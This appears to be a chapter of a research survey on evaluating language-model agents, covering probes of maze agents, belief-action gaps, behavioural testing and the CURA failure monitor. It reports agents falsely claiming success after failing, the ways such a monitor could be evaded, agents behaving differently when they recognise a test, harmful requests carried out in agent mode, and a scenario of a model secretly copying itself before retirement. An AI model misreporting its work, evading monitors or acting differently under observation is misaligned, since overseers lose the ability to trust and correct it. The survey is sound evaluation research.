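A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Activations retain much of what a model has read. A probe could probably detect that a maze's instructions are in English, even though the language does not determine which way the agent turns. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* found that probes could read several facts about the nesting in small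 networks trained on nested brackets, but that these facts played different causal roles. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the causal role of such information also differed between models. Probes could read which category a concept belonged to in all four models tested, but editing that information had little effect on the words Qwen3 14B predicted.

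Successful edits also need careful interpretation. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points out that an edit can change behaviour without showing which concept caused the change.

### A blurry map of the maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b text mazes with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and the agent. The agent could see the whole maze and chose one move at a time. The researchers generated 300 mazes in five sizes and six wall densities, ran the agent ten times on each, and compared every move with the shortest route. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in 7×7 mazes to 78.7% in 15×15 mazes, and from 100% with no inner walls to 66.6% at the highest density.

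The researchers then rearranged the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's success or accuracy, so the agent probably did not depend on a habit such as heading for one corner. But the test compared averages, so the agent may still have made its mistakes in different places.

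Other mazes contained a key. When the agent needed it to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. The moves alone do not show whether the agent had misread the maze or had read it correctly and taken the key anyway.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a given maze cell held a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. Each probe received the cell's coordinates and the agent's activations at the last few tokens before it began to reason. Repeating the prediction for every cell produced a map. In 11×11 mazes, a small neural network got 75.7% of the cells right, and a linear probe got 39.1%. A probe could get some cells right without the activations, because the outer cells, which make up 40 of the 121, are always walls. Comparing these results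 with those of a probe given only the coordinates would show how much the activations add.

The probe's maps were blurry. It usually labelled the correct cell as the agent or the goal, but often gave neighbouring cells the same label. The single most likely cell was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest mazes.

The accuracy of the map fell from about 75% to 60% after the agent had reasoned. A separate decoder, trained to predict the agent's next ten moves, improved from 41.5% to 66.5% accuracy on the first move. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the maze towards representing the next move. However, the maze is still in the prompt, so the model can use it even if a probe at the end of the reasoning decodes it poorly.

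### Judging moves by the decoded map

An agent can pursue its goal and still make a wrong move if it is mistaken about the maze. For example, it may move left because it believes the goal is on the left when it is on the right. To identify such moves, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. Averaged over the five sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the true maze were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate representations explain a substantial share of the failures.

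Moves that were optimal only in the true maze weaken that conclusion. In the largest mazes, about 13% of all moves were optimal only on the decoded map and about 13% only in the true maze. In the smallest mazes, the figures were roughly 1% and 9%. If the decoded maps captured what the agent believed, its moves should have been optimal on them more often than in the true maze. Overall, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% in the true maze. Many wrong moves will also be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good.

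Arghal and colleagues attribute the poorer fit to choosing a single cell for the agent and another for the goal, which discards the blur in the map. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for each, the maps fitted the agent's moves better than the true maze did. But if a move counts as a match whenever it is optimal for any of the candidate positions, adding candidates can raise the score but never lower it. Comparing these maps with equally blurry ones centred on random cells would show whether the decoded positions mattered.

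The researchers also used patching to look for a causal link. They made pairs of 7×7 mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They kept the pairs in which the agent had chosen well both times, then copied activations from one run into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, whether they patched the maze text or the places where the probes had worked. Patching all layers at once did change it, but according to the paper's main text, only when they patched the maze text or the token just before the move. The move stayed the same, as expected, in the 144 control runs.

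The success with all layers provides little evidence about the decoded map. Replacing every layer's activations for the maze text is close to showing the model the other maze, because it supplies nearly everything the model would have computed from that maze. Replacing them just before the move is close to copying the other run's answer. Arghal and colleagues interpret the failures at single layers as a sign that the information is spread across the network. Cui and Luo (2026) found in *Do Agents Think Deeper?* that agents used more and deeper layers in later turns, so the layers that matter may also change during a task.

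### Separating bad choices from missing information

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model in a 9×9 maze with a key and a locked door. Their main data come from 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. For each decision, they compared the move the agent chose after reasoning with the move it chose when forced to answer straight from the prompt.

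They trained probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, then combined the results into a probability for each of the 142 possible states. To estimate how much the agent valued each state, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that would make the agent's choices likely. If the agent usually steps towards the key, for example, states near the key get higher values.

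With beliefs and values in hand, they could calculate the expected regret of a move, which is how much value it gives up, on average, compared with choosing the best move in each state. They split it into two parts:

expected regret = R + I

R = expected value of the best single move − expected value of the chosen move

I = expected value if the agent learned the true state before choosing − expected value of the best single move

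R is the belief-action gap, which is large when the agent's own beliefs and values favour a different move from the one it makes. I is the value of knowing the true state. It depends on how uncertain the agent is, not on which move it makes.

Suppose an agent gives state A a probability of 0.8 and state B a probability of 0.2. Going left is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and going right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The agent goes right, which has an expected value of 0.2. Going left has an expected value of 0.8, so R is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agent that learned the state first would always get 1, so I is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Expected regret is their sum, 0.8. If the agent had gone left, R would have been 0 and expected regret would have been 0.2, all of it due to uncertainty.

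The table gives the averages for all decisions and for the 762 in states that the probes had not seen in training.

| | All, before reasoning | All, after reasoning | Held-out, before reasoning | Held-out, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| R (belief-action gap) | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| I (value of knowing the state) | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

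In the held-out states, expected regret hardly changed, but *R* fell by more than a third and *I* rose. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

A less precise probe could produce the same pattern. In the example above, suppose the probe's estimate changes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent still goes right. R falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and I rises from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the agent's action is the same. The probes did become less precise after reasoning. In held-out states, their estimate of the agent's position was within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it. R also fell in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct both before and after reasoning, but the probabilities were more spread out after reasoning there too, so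 this check does not rule out lower precision as the cause.

The blur may come from the probe rather than the agent, which could see the whole maze at every step. In 15 states, Okcu and colleagues asked the model whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, and it always answered correctly. Estimates from its activations were correct 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether the activations were from before or after reasoning.

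The estimated values are also uncertain. They predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The forced moves were unevenly spread over the four directions, so always guessing the most common one might have matched the 29.2%. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the same R may not mean the same thing in both. However, R fell at every setting they tried for how strictly choices follow values.

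In a separate four-room maze, Okcu and colleagues trained the value model on the best moves instead of the agent's own, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. They take this as a sign that the activations contain a clearer ordering of good and bad moves than the agent's behaviour shows. The activations do seem to contain the information needed to find a route. But the best moves follow a fixed rule while the agent's are partly random, so the best moves should be easier to predict from any accurate record of position.

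Three decisions show the gap more directly. Each time, the agent walked into a wall, although when the researchers asked, the model correctly said that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, and the question may have drawn the model's attention to a wall it had not considered when it moved.

### Settling on a move

Okcu and colleagues also used forced answering to track the agent's preferred move through 1,276 decisions. The agent changed its preference six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text contained an identifiable statement of the final choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Mo and colleagues found that forced answers to mathematics problems can be placeholders, but here a preference counted as settled only if it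 stayed the same to the end.

The changes of preference rarely came with a change in what the model reported about its surroundings. The researchers compared the model's answers to six questions about the neighbouring walls, the key and the door at 682 such changes. At least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases. The agent dropped an optimal move for a worse one in 161 cases, and in 66 of those all six answers were right throughout. However, the six questions do not cover the route to the goal, so an agent could know that the cell on its left is open and still be wrong about where it leads.

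To test whether the reasoning text affects the move, Okcu and colleagues gave the model the prompt from one decision and the beginning of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model mostly followed the transplanted reasoning, even though its prompt showed the actual maze. It assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the prompt's own decision. This was true even when they used only the first tenth of the reasoning.

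The researchers could get the same effect by adding a single sentence saying that the correct move was the agent's second choice. The agent switched to the correct move every time its confidence in the eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when its confidence was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the agent's preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

A probe on the activations of the last 12 tokens of the agent's reasoning could predict how decided the agent was, with a correlation of 0.77 between prediction and measurement. Much of this was predictable from the length of the reasoning alone, which gave a correlation of 0.64. Editing the activations worked much less well than reading them. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens at one layer with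 those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

Some of the failure may have occurred because the probe and the edits concerned different things. Activations that show how decided an agent is do not necessarily show which move it has chosen. The researchers also had no edit known to work on this model, so they could not check that their method could steer it. They say their results do not rule out the possibility that the model uses the information. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar failure in a study of how models respond to gains and losses. A probe could read the relevant condition, but steering along the same direction did not control the answers.

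### Runs that agree and are wrong

An agent that settles early may have found the answer or stopped looking too soon. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested whether activations can show that an agent has settled. Their agent, built on Llama-3.1-70B, answered 100 questions by searching for and reading documents. They ran it ten times on each question and measured how similar its activations at the fourth step were across the runs. If the runs had settled on the same approach, the activations should have been similar.

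Questions whose runs had more similar activations also had runs of more consistent length (a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and variation in length). But runs that retrieve the same documents will have similar activations because the model is reading the same text. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted consistency better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the activations added almost nothing. The correlation with activation similarity also appeared only on the easy questions, where it was −0.57. It was −0.02 on the hard ones, where a warning of premature settling would be most useful.

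Similarity did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 for the 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 for the 21 on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what would be expected if higher similarity indicated correctness. Probes trained to predict whether an individual run would be correct did no better than chance.

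Mehta and Datta suggest using the measure to decide where more runs or human review would help. A monitor given three partial runs per question could distinguish stable questions from unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.81. When they told the agent to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28% less than with filler text of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve; more consistent behaviour does not help if the agent has misread the question.

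### Losing track before making an invalid move

An agent does not have to remember much in a fully visible maze. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies tasks that require more memory, such as moving objects between rooms and containers in a set order. After every action, the agent rewrote a structured description of the current situation, which it read before choosing the next action. The researchers compared this description with the true state in the simulator. They call the description the agent's world model, but it is text that the agent writes, and they did not examine activations.

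Success fell abruptly as the tasks grew. On the object puzzle, with the fewest dependencies between steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 things to track and never with 20. A finer scan put the drop at about 14. Song and Cai's estimates only loosely fit their claim that stronger models reach this point later, since GPT-4o reached it at about 16 and the smaller GPT-4o mini at about 19.

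Near the drop, they checked whether the description or the actions went wrong first. They counted the description as failed when its agreement with the true state, averaged over recent steps, fell below half. In failed runs where both went wrong, the description failed before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases, in the same step in 22% to 26%, and after it in at most 3%. The description's median lead was two steps in all three environments and for both models.

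We would expect this order from the design, because the agent chose its actions from the description. If the description says the key is in the drawer when it is in the box, the agent makes an invalid attempt to take it from the drawer. The result is still useful, since an evaluator who compares the description with the simulator could often stop the agent before its first invalid action. Outside a simulator, the evaluator would need another way to know the true state.

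The averages are somewhat hard to reconcile with the two-step lead. Two steps before the first invalid action, agreement with the true state still averaged 63% to 73%, although it should have dropped below 50% in at least half the runs by then. This is possible if the remaining runs had nearly perfect agreement or if some descriptions temporarily recovered.

Recording activations in the same runs would help locate the failure. If the model wrote that the key was in the drawer, but a probe of its activations still gave the correct location, the box, then the model would have lost the information while writing the description. If the probe was also wrong, the failure would have occurred earlier.

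### When activations and answers disagree

*Represented but misread* (2026) divides a model's judgment into two stages. The model first encodes the relevant features of a text in its activations, then turns them into an answer, and it can fail at either stage. For example, the paper cites evidence that models encode whether they wrote a text but fail to report it. An output benchmark would rate such a model as unable to recognise its own writing.

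Some of the gap between what a model's activations contain and what it answers may disappear when the model writes out its reasoning. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Qwen3 models correctly judged whether arguments were logically valid 81% to 91% of the time without writing any reasoning. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, all ten in the study exceeded 89%. They also became less likely to call an argument valid merely because its conclusion was believable.

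Sometimes the information appears to be missing from the activations as well. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that when sources cited impossible numbers, those numbers influenced models about 74% as much as valid ones. Probes could detect what kind of method a source used and whether it gave numbers, even in subject areas outside their training data, but they could not reliably detect at any layer whether the numbers were valid. Asking such a model to rely more on what it already represents would probably not help, though another kind of probe might find something that these simple ones missed. Sun and colleagues trained a probe on solutions that GPT-oss-20B had judged correctly. The probe did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had passed, perhaps because it had learned to predict the model's verdict.

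A model can also behave correctly while a probe finds nothing. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model chose between two actions well enough to pass the study's test of competence, but a probe meant to read information about the paths those actions led to was right in only 2.0% of paired tests. A program that used a few features of the text and the model's choice was right in 19.5%. Later checks showed that the design had made the probe insensitive to the labels it was supposed to tell apart, so its failure was not evidence that the information was absent. Similarly, many maze moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the true maze, 61.1% of them in the largest mazes and 86.6% in the smallest.

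In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods which map activations onto beliefs and desires are too fragile alone, and that researchers should combine them with demanding tests of behaviour in varied settings. The mazes would allow such a test. Suppose a probe repeatedly decodes the agent's position as one cell to the left of its true position. Researchers could add a wall that changes the best move from the decoded position but not from the true one, and check that the probe still makes the same error. The agent should then change its move if it believes it is at the decoded position, and keep the same move if it knows its true position.

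## Behavioural tests that vary the task

Without access to an agent's activations, an evaluator can still change a maze and see whether the agent's moves change. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that evaluators should study AI agents as scientists study animals and people, by observing what they do, changing their surroundings and observing again. In one of their examples, two agents each submit a bug fix that passes every test. One agent has written special cases for the test inputs, while the other has corrected the underlying fault. The size and structure of their edits may differ, and the fixes would probably give different results on new inputs.

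Cherep and colleagues define the problem formally. An outcome score M does not identify a property φ, such as an agent's strategy, if two agents can have the same M but different φ. A behavioural test T fills the gap if it meets this condition:

if φ(agent 1) ≠ φ(agent 2), then T(agent 1) ≠ T(agent 2)

The definition does not guarantee that such a test exists. If two agents reason differently but would act alike in every situation, no behavioural test can tell them apart. Cherep and colleagues treat the study of activations as a complement to behavioural tests, which researchers can use to investigate how a network produces a pattern those tests have found.

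### Four ways to vary a task

Suppose an agent approves invoices for a company. It should compare each invoice with the order and the delivery record, but it has learned to approve anything under £500 from a familiar supplier. Both methods give the same answer on most invoices, so the agent could score well on a benchmark built from past ones.

An evaluator can submit the same invoice ten times to check whether an agent's answers vary by chance. This test won't detect the £500 rule, because an agent that follows the rule gives the same answer every time.

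Close variants change details that should not affect the agent's answer, such as the date or the supplier's name. If the agent refuses after the supplier's name changes, this suggests that it relies on familiar suppliers.

The evaluator can also change evidence that should affect the agent's decision. If the evaluator edits the delivery record to show that the goods never arrived, a sound agent has to switch from approval to refusal.

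An evaluator who already suspects the £500 rule can write cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, such as a £300 invoice with no order and a £5,000 invoice with complete records. Both kinds matter because an agent that refused everything would handle the £300 invoice correctly. The altered false-belief stories described earlier distinguish a shortcut from sound reasoning in the same way, while the rearranged mazes are close variants.

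Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that good evidence of reasoning combines stability under irrelevant changes with sensitivity to relevant ones. Two systems may both fail at first and later reach the right answer, one by revising the part of its proposal that the feedback contradicted and the other by producing new proposals until one works. To distinguish them, Kim and Kim propose fixing the number of attempts and checking whether each revision matches the new evidence. They accept that different internal mechanisms could produce the same responses, and that it can be hard to change one feature of a task without changing others.

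### Easy questions asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) comb ​ines repetition with close variants. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families of four questions that test the same skill with different details. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools. The benchmark tests single answers rather than a series of actions, so it measures the reliability of the models that agents are built on.

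The main score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right in 16 runs, four for each question. If a model answered a question correctly in c of its six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. The family's score is the product of this figure for its four questions. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. It has given 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

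| Model | Right on a single try | Whole family right in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on whole families. Two models with similar scores on the usual single-try measure can therefore differ a great deal in reliability. Refusals count as failures, which accounts for 4.4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall.

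A low family score can have different causes. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy hardly fell when it had to answer the same question correctly four times (97.5%), so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half came from questions that it sometimes answered correctly, which is the only kind of error that suggests an unstable process.

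The results for variants are harder to interpret. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and Kelly and colleagues infer that the models seldom lack the basic ability. But different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with wrong answers in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three questions together had 11 errors. The errors in this family suggest a specific difficulty with one picture more than general inconsistency, even though people may see the four questions as equivalent.

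Kelly and colleagues also attribute 73% of the wrong answers to misperceived images, especially wrong positions and miscounted objects, rather than to faulty reasoning. Setting Gemini 4 Carbon to reason for longer raised its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions.

Two smaller groups of errors bear more directly on reasoning. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle although the question had changed a key detail, or it accepted a false premise. Tests that vary the task are meant to expose such shortcuts. In another 42 cases, the response worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer, so the output score understated the quality of the reasoning. This combination of correct reasoning and a wrong answer did not occur in the physics solutions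 that Yeadon and colleagues labelled. Claude Fable 5.2, which was one of the models tested, assigned the causes, and a second model agreed with it on 84% of cases.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the rates do not apply to easy questions in general. The rates also do not show that people are more reliable than the models, because the study did not test whether people stay correct over repeated runs and variants. Four people each answered one question from every family once and were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' accuracy on a single try.

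An agent's behaviour can also be consistent without being sound. The invoice agent would give the same verdict in 16 runs, and it would pass every variant that kept the amount under £500 and the supplier familiar.

### Answers without written steps

Behavioural tests can also measure how much reasoning a model does without writing it down. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) had 18 models indicate the answer to a problem by the language of their reply. In a typical item, the model had to answer an unrelated question in French if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model had to settle the comparison before its first word, so it could not use written steps. GPT-4.5 did best, with 74.7% correct over 4,000 items, and the weakest model scored 11.5%.

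English was never the correct choice in the main test, so a model could get full marks by always using the other language. Hagendorff and Fabi ran a smaller version in which English was always correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. They take this as evidence that the models were not using shortcuts. But models tend to reply in the language of the prompt, so a model that ignored the problem could do well on this version. Only a high score on both versions by the same model would be good evidence that it had solved the problems.

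A further test with harder sums had the same weakness. It told the model to reply in English if a sum equalled a given number and in another language otherwise, but the given number was always wrong. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8% on these items after scoring 39.9% on the main test. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that it used a shortcut, and say they cannot rule out shortcuts in general. Including items where the given number was correct would have distinguished models that did the sum from those that always chose the other language.

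The models Hagendorff and Fabi tested are now old. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon at its low setting reported no reasoning text before its answers. Its accuracy on a single try was 88.7%, down from 94.1% at its high setting, but its family score fell further, from 76.6% to 56.7%. Without reasoning text, the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 83.8% to 55.0% on a single try and from 44.7% to 8.0% on families. A recent large model can evidently answer many easy questions without a chain of thought, though less reliably. The comparison with Hagendorff and Fabi is loose, since Kelly and colleagues let models write steps in the answer itself.

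### Agents that report success after failing

The easiest way to learn whether an agent succeeded at a task is to ask it. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested how reliable such reports are. Their agent, built on qwen3.7-plus, operated a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. It fully solved 290. In the 71 runs that failed, the agent never reported failure. It claimed success in 64, ran out of steps in six, and was stopped by a content filter in one.

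The agent's claims of success carried almost no information about whether it had solved the task. It had succeeded in 267 of the 331 runs that ended with such a claim (80.7%), compared with 80.3% of all tasks. Claims by an older and weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, were somewhat more informative. It solved 32.1% of all tasks and 44.9% of those it claimed to have solved.

The agent was often franker in the reasoning it wrote while working than in its final report. In one failed run it wrote that it had "been going in circles", then declared the task done. Phrases such as "not working" and "different approach" appeared an average of 25.6 times per failed run and 3.5 times per successful one. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, so relative to length the phrases were roughly three times as frequent in them. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of deliberate deception.

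CURA is a monitor that uses the agent's log, screenshots and reasoning text, but not its activations. It measures, among other things, how much text the agent writes, how often it says it will change approach but then repeats a recent action, and how far the next screen differs from what successful runs would predict. CURA distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.828, where 0.5 is chance.

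That is far better than the agent's own reports, but most of it comes from how much text the agent wrote. Text length alone gave an AUROC of 0.802, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. An agent in trouble tends to write more, and the more elaborate signals add little once the run is over.

They may help more while the agent is still working. After each step, the monitor updates a running total:

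new risk = max(0, old risk + S − 0.5)

S combines six signals, each expressed in standard deviations from normal. Irregularities add up if they persist but fade if they are brief. At one setting, the alarm sounds when the total reaches 16.97, so an agent whose signals add up to 1.5 at every step would trigger it at step 17. The researchers chose this threshold from successful runs so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of such runs would trigger it. The alarm caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and sounded in 6.6% of successful runs. In a stricter test that used separate data to set and check the alarm, it caught 41% of the 71 failures, about five more than the 34% caught by alarms based only on the amount of text or the number of steps.

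CURA can detect an agent that is struggling, but it misses the failures that look most like sound work. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle visibly, but 22% in web-browsing tasks and none in document or media-player tasks. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same agent scored 0.99 when the researchers supplied the right content, yet the way it worked did not distinguish the two runs. An agent could also evade detection by keeping its runs short and leaving out phrases that signal trouble.

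### What a model says it would do

Typical safety questionnaires describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. The answer is a prediction, which is further removed from what the model actually does than a report on a finished task. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) reproduces an item that casts the model as a babysitter and lets it choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Any model that can recognise the acceptable answer will pass, whatever it would do with real tools and a real task.

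Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare a model answering such questions with an agent built on the same model, and find four differences that matter.

- *Input.* A questionnaire states the morally important facts in a few sentences. An agent may have to notice them among emails, files and chat messages.
- *Output.* The model chooses from a short list of options. An agent composes its own actions from many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
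- *Interaction.* The questionnaire ends after one reply. An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts, so errors and harms can build up.
- *Processing.* The software around an agent gives it a memory and prompts it to plan, which can change what the same model decides.

They illustrate the difference in input with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model is told that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it will. In the working version, the news appears in a cheerful email about an upgrade, between lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody mentions copying. An agent in that position might never consider copying itself, or might consider it without the cue that someone is asking about its ethics.

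Direct evidence shows that models' answers and actions diverge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when acting as agents. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model standard safety training and found that it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Small changes of wording can also change a model's answers, and if a model gives two different predictions for the same situation, at least one is wrong.

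Some of the other evidence is weaker. For example, prompting a model to explore several lines of reasoning raised its success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. That shows a gain in ability, but a more capable agent could still have the same priorities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that whether questionnaires predict agents' behaviour still has to be tested empirically. Until it is, questionnaires mostly show whether a model knows which answer people approve of. Researchers could give many models both the questionnaire and matching tasks in a simulated workplace, then measure how well the answers predict the actions.

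### Identical behaviour from different processes

Better tests of behaviour avoid these problems but face an older objection. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent. His best-known example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers did all the thinking in advance, by listing every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with everything said so far and types the next line.

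Varying the questions does not expose this machine, because the list covers every variation. The list would, however, be impossibly long. If each of 20 exchanges allowed only 1,000 sensible remarks, it would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of remarks. Nobody could build such a machine, but Block only needs it to be possible in principle, because his claim is about what intelligence is. He also does not require a machine to think as people do. Martians who reasoned by different methods could still be intelligent, so an unfamiliar process is not necessarily unsound.

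Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) raise a more practical objection in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They ask what an observer can infer about an agent's world model, its implicit picture of what causes what. They assume that the agent knows the effects of its actions in the situations observed so far and always chooses what it believes is best. In their example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The observer wants to know which one the agent would choose for patients after a second drug has improved their blood pressure. The table gives the share of patients who do well under two world models that fit all the records equally well.

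| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records, both world models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, world model A | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, world model B | 80% | 40% |

An agent with either model prefers treatment 1 for the patients in the records, so the observer could not determine which model the agent has from any amount of further data on those patients. With the second drug, an agent with model A would still choose treatment 1, while an agent with model B would switch to treatment 0.

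In other cases, past behaviour rules out some choices, and Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities. But if the agent learns that something about blood pressure will be different, but not what, the observer cannot rule out any choice.

One of their results concerns whether the agent believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as another sex or race. The agent's observed behaviour is always compatible with this belief and with a wide range of others. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from these observations whether the agent means to be fair in this sense.

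### How far varied tests can answer the objection

A possible remedy in the medical example is to test the agent on some patients who take the second drug. Defenders of behavioural testing can generalise this and argue that no practical shortcut will pass every test if the tests are varied enough.

Some mathematical results support the reply. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the basic method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. The evaluator changes the situation gradually until the agent switches. At that point the agent must expect equal value from both, which gives an equation for its beliefs. Suppose a cure by treatment A earns the agent 1 point and the evaluator gradually raises the points for a cure by B. An agent that switches to B at 0.8 points believes B is 1.25 times as likely to work. The method requires the evaluator to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

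Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result. They consider agents that can pursue many goals made up of several steps, and they offer such an agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its action reveals which one it is more likely to achieve. From enough of these choices, an algorithm can estimate P, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, with this limit on the error:

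error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For a probability of 0.5 and δ = 10%, the error is at most 0.37 when n = 5, 0.11 when n = 50 and 0.05 when n = 200. In a small simulated world, the method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

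So an agent cannot succeed at a wide range of long tasks without information about how its world works. But the theorem covers only worlds that the agent can observe completely, which excludes most offices and hospitals. It also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues show that even perfect behaviour by such agents need not reveal anything about the world model. They also say that their proof does not show that an agent uses its information about the world, for example to plan. A giant table of the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem too, so the result does not refute Block's argument. But the table would have to contain as much information about the world as a good model of it, which explains why small shortcuts tend to fail.

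Whether a set of tests is varied enough depends more on what it varies than on its size. If results on different variants are independent, a shortcut that gives the right answer on half of all new variants has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten. A shortcut that is right on 95% of variants has about a 60% chance of passing ten, and it takes 90 variants to bring that chance below 1%. A single case designed to break the shortcut would be better at exposing it than either set, but the evaluator has to think of that case. The lookalike questions in *Humanity's First Exam* change surface details, so they are good at finding unreliable answers but less suited to finding a rule that works on all four. The document task that CURA missed would need a variant that requires a different style.

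Varying the task easily exposes the £500 rule, because an evaluator can write invoices on which the rule gives wrong answers. It works less well when an agent behaves differently when it is being checked. Apollo Research warns that an agent may recognise a test without saying so in its chain of thought. The agent may then behave carefully throughout. Adding more variants does not help if the agent can tell that they are all tests.

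## Developers' internal assessments of their own models

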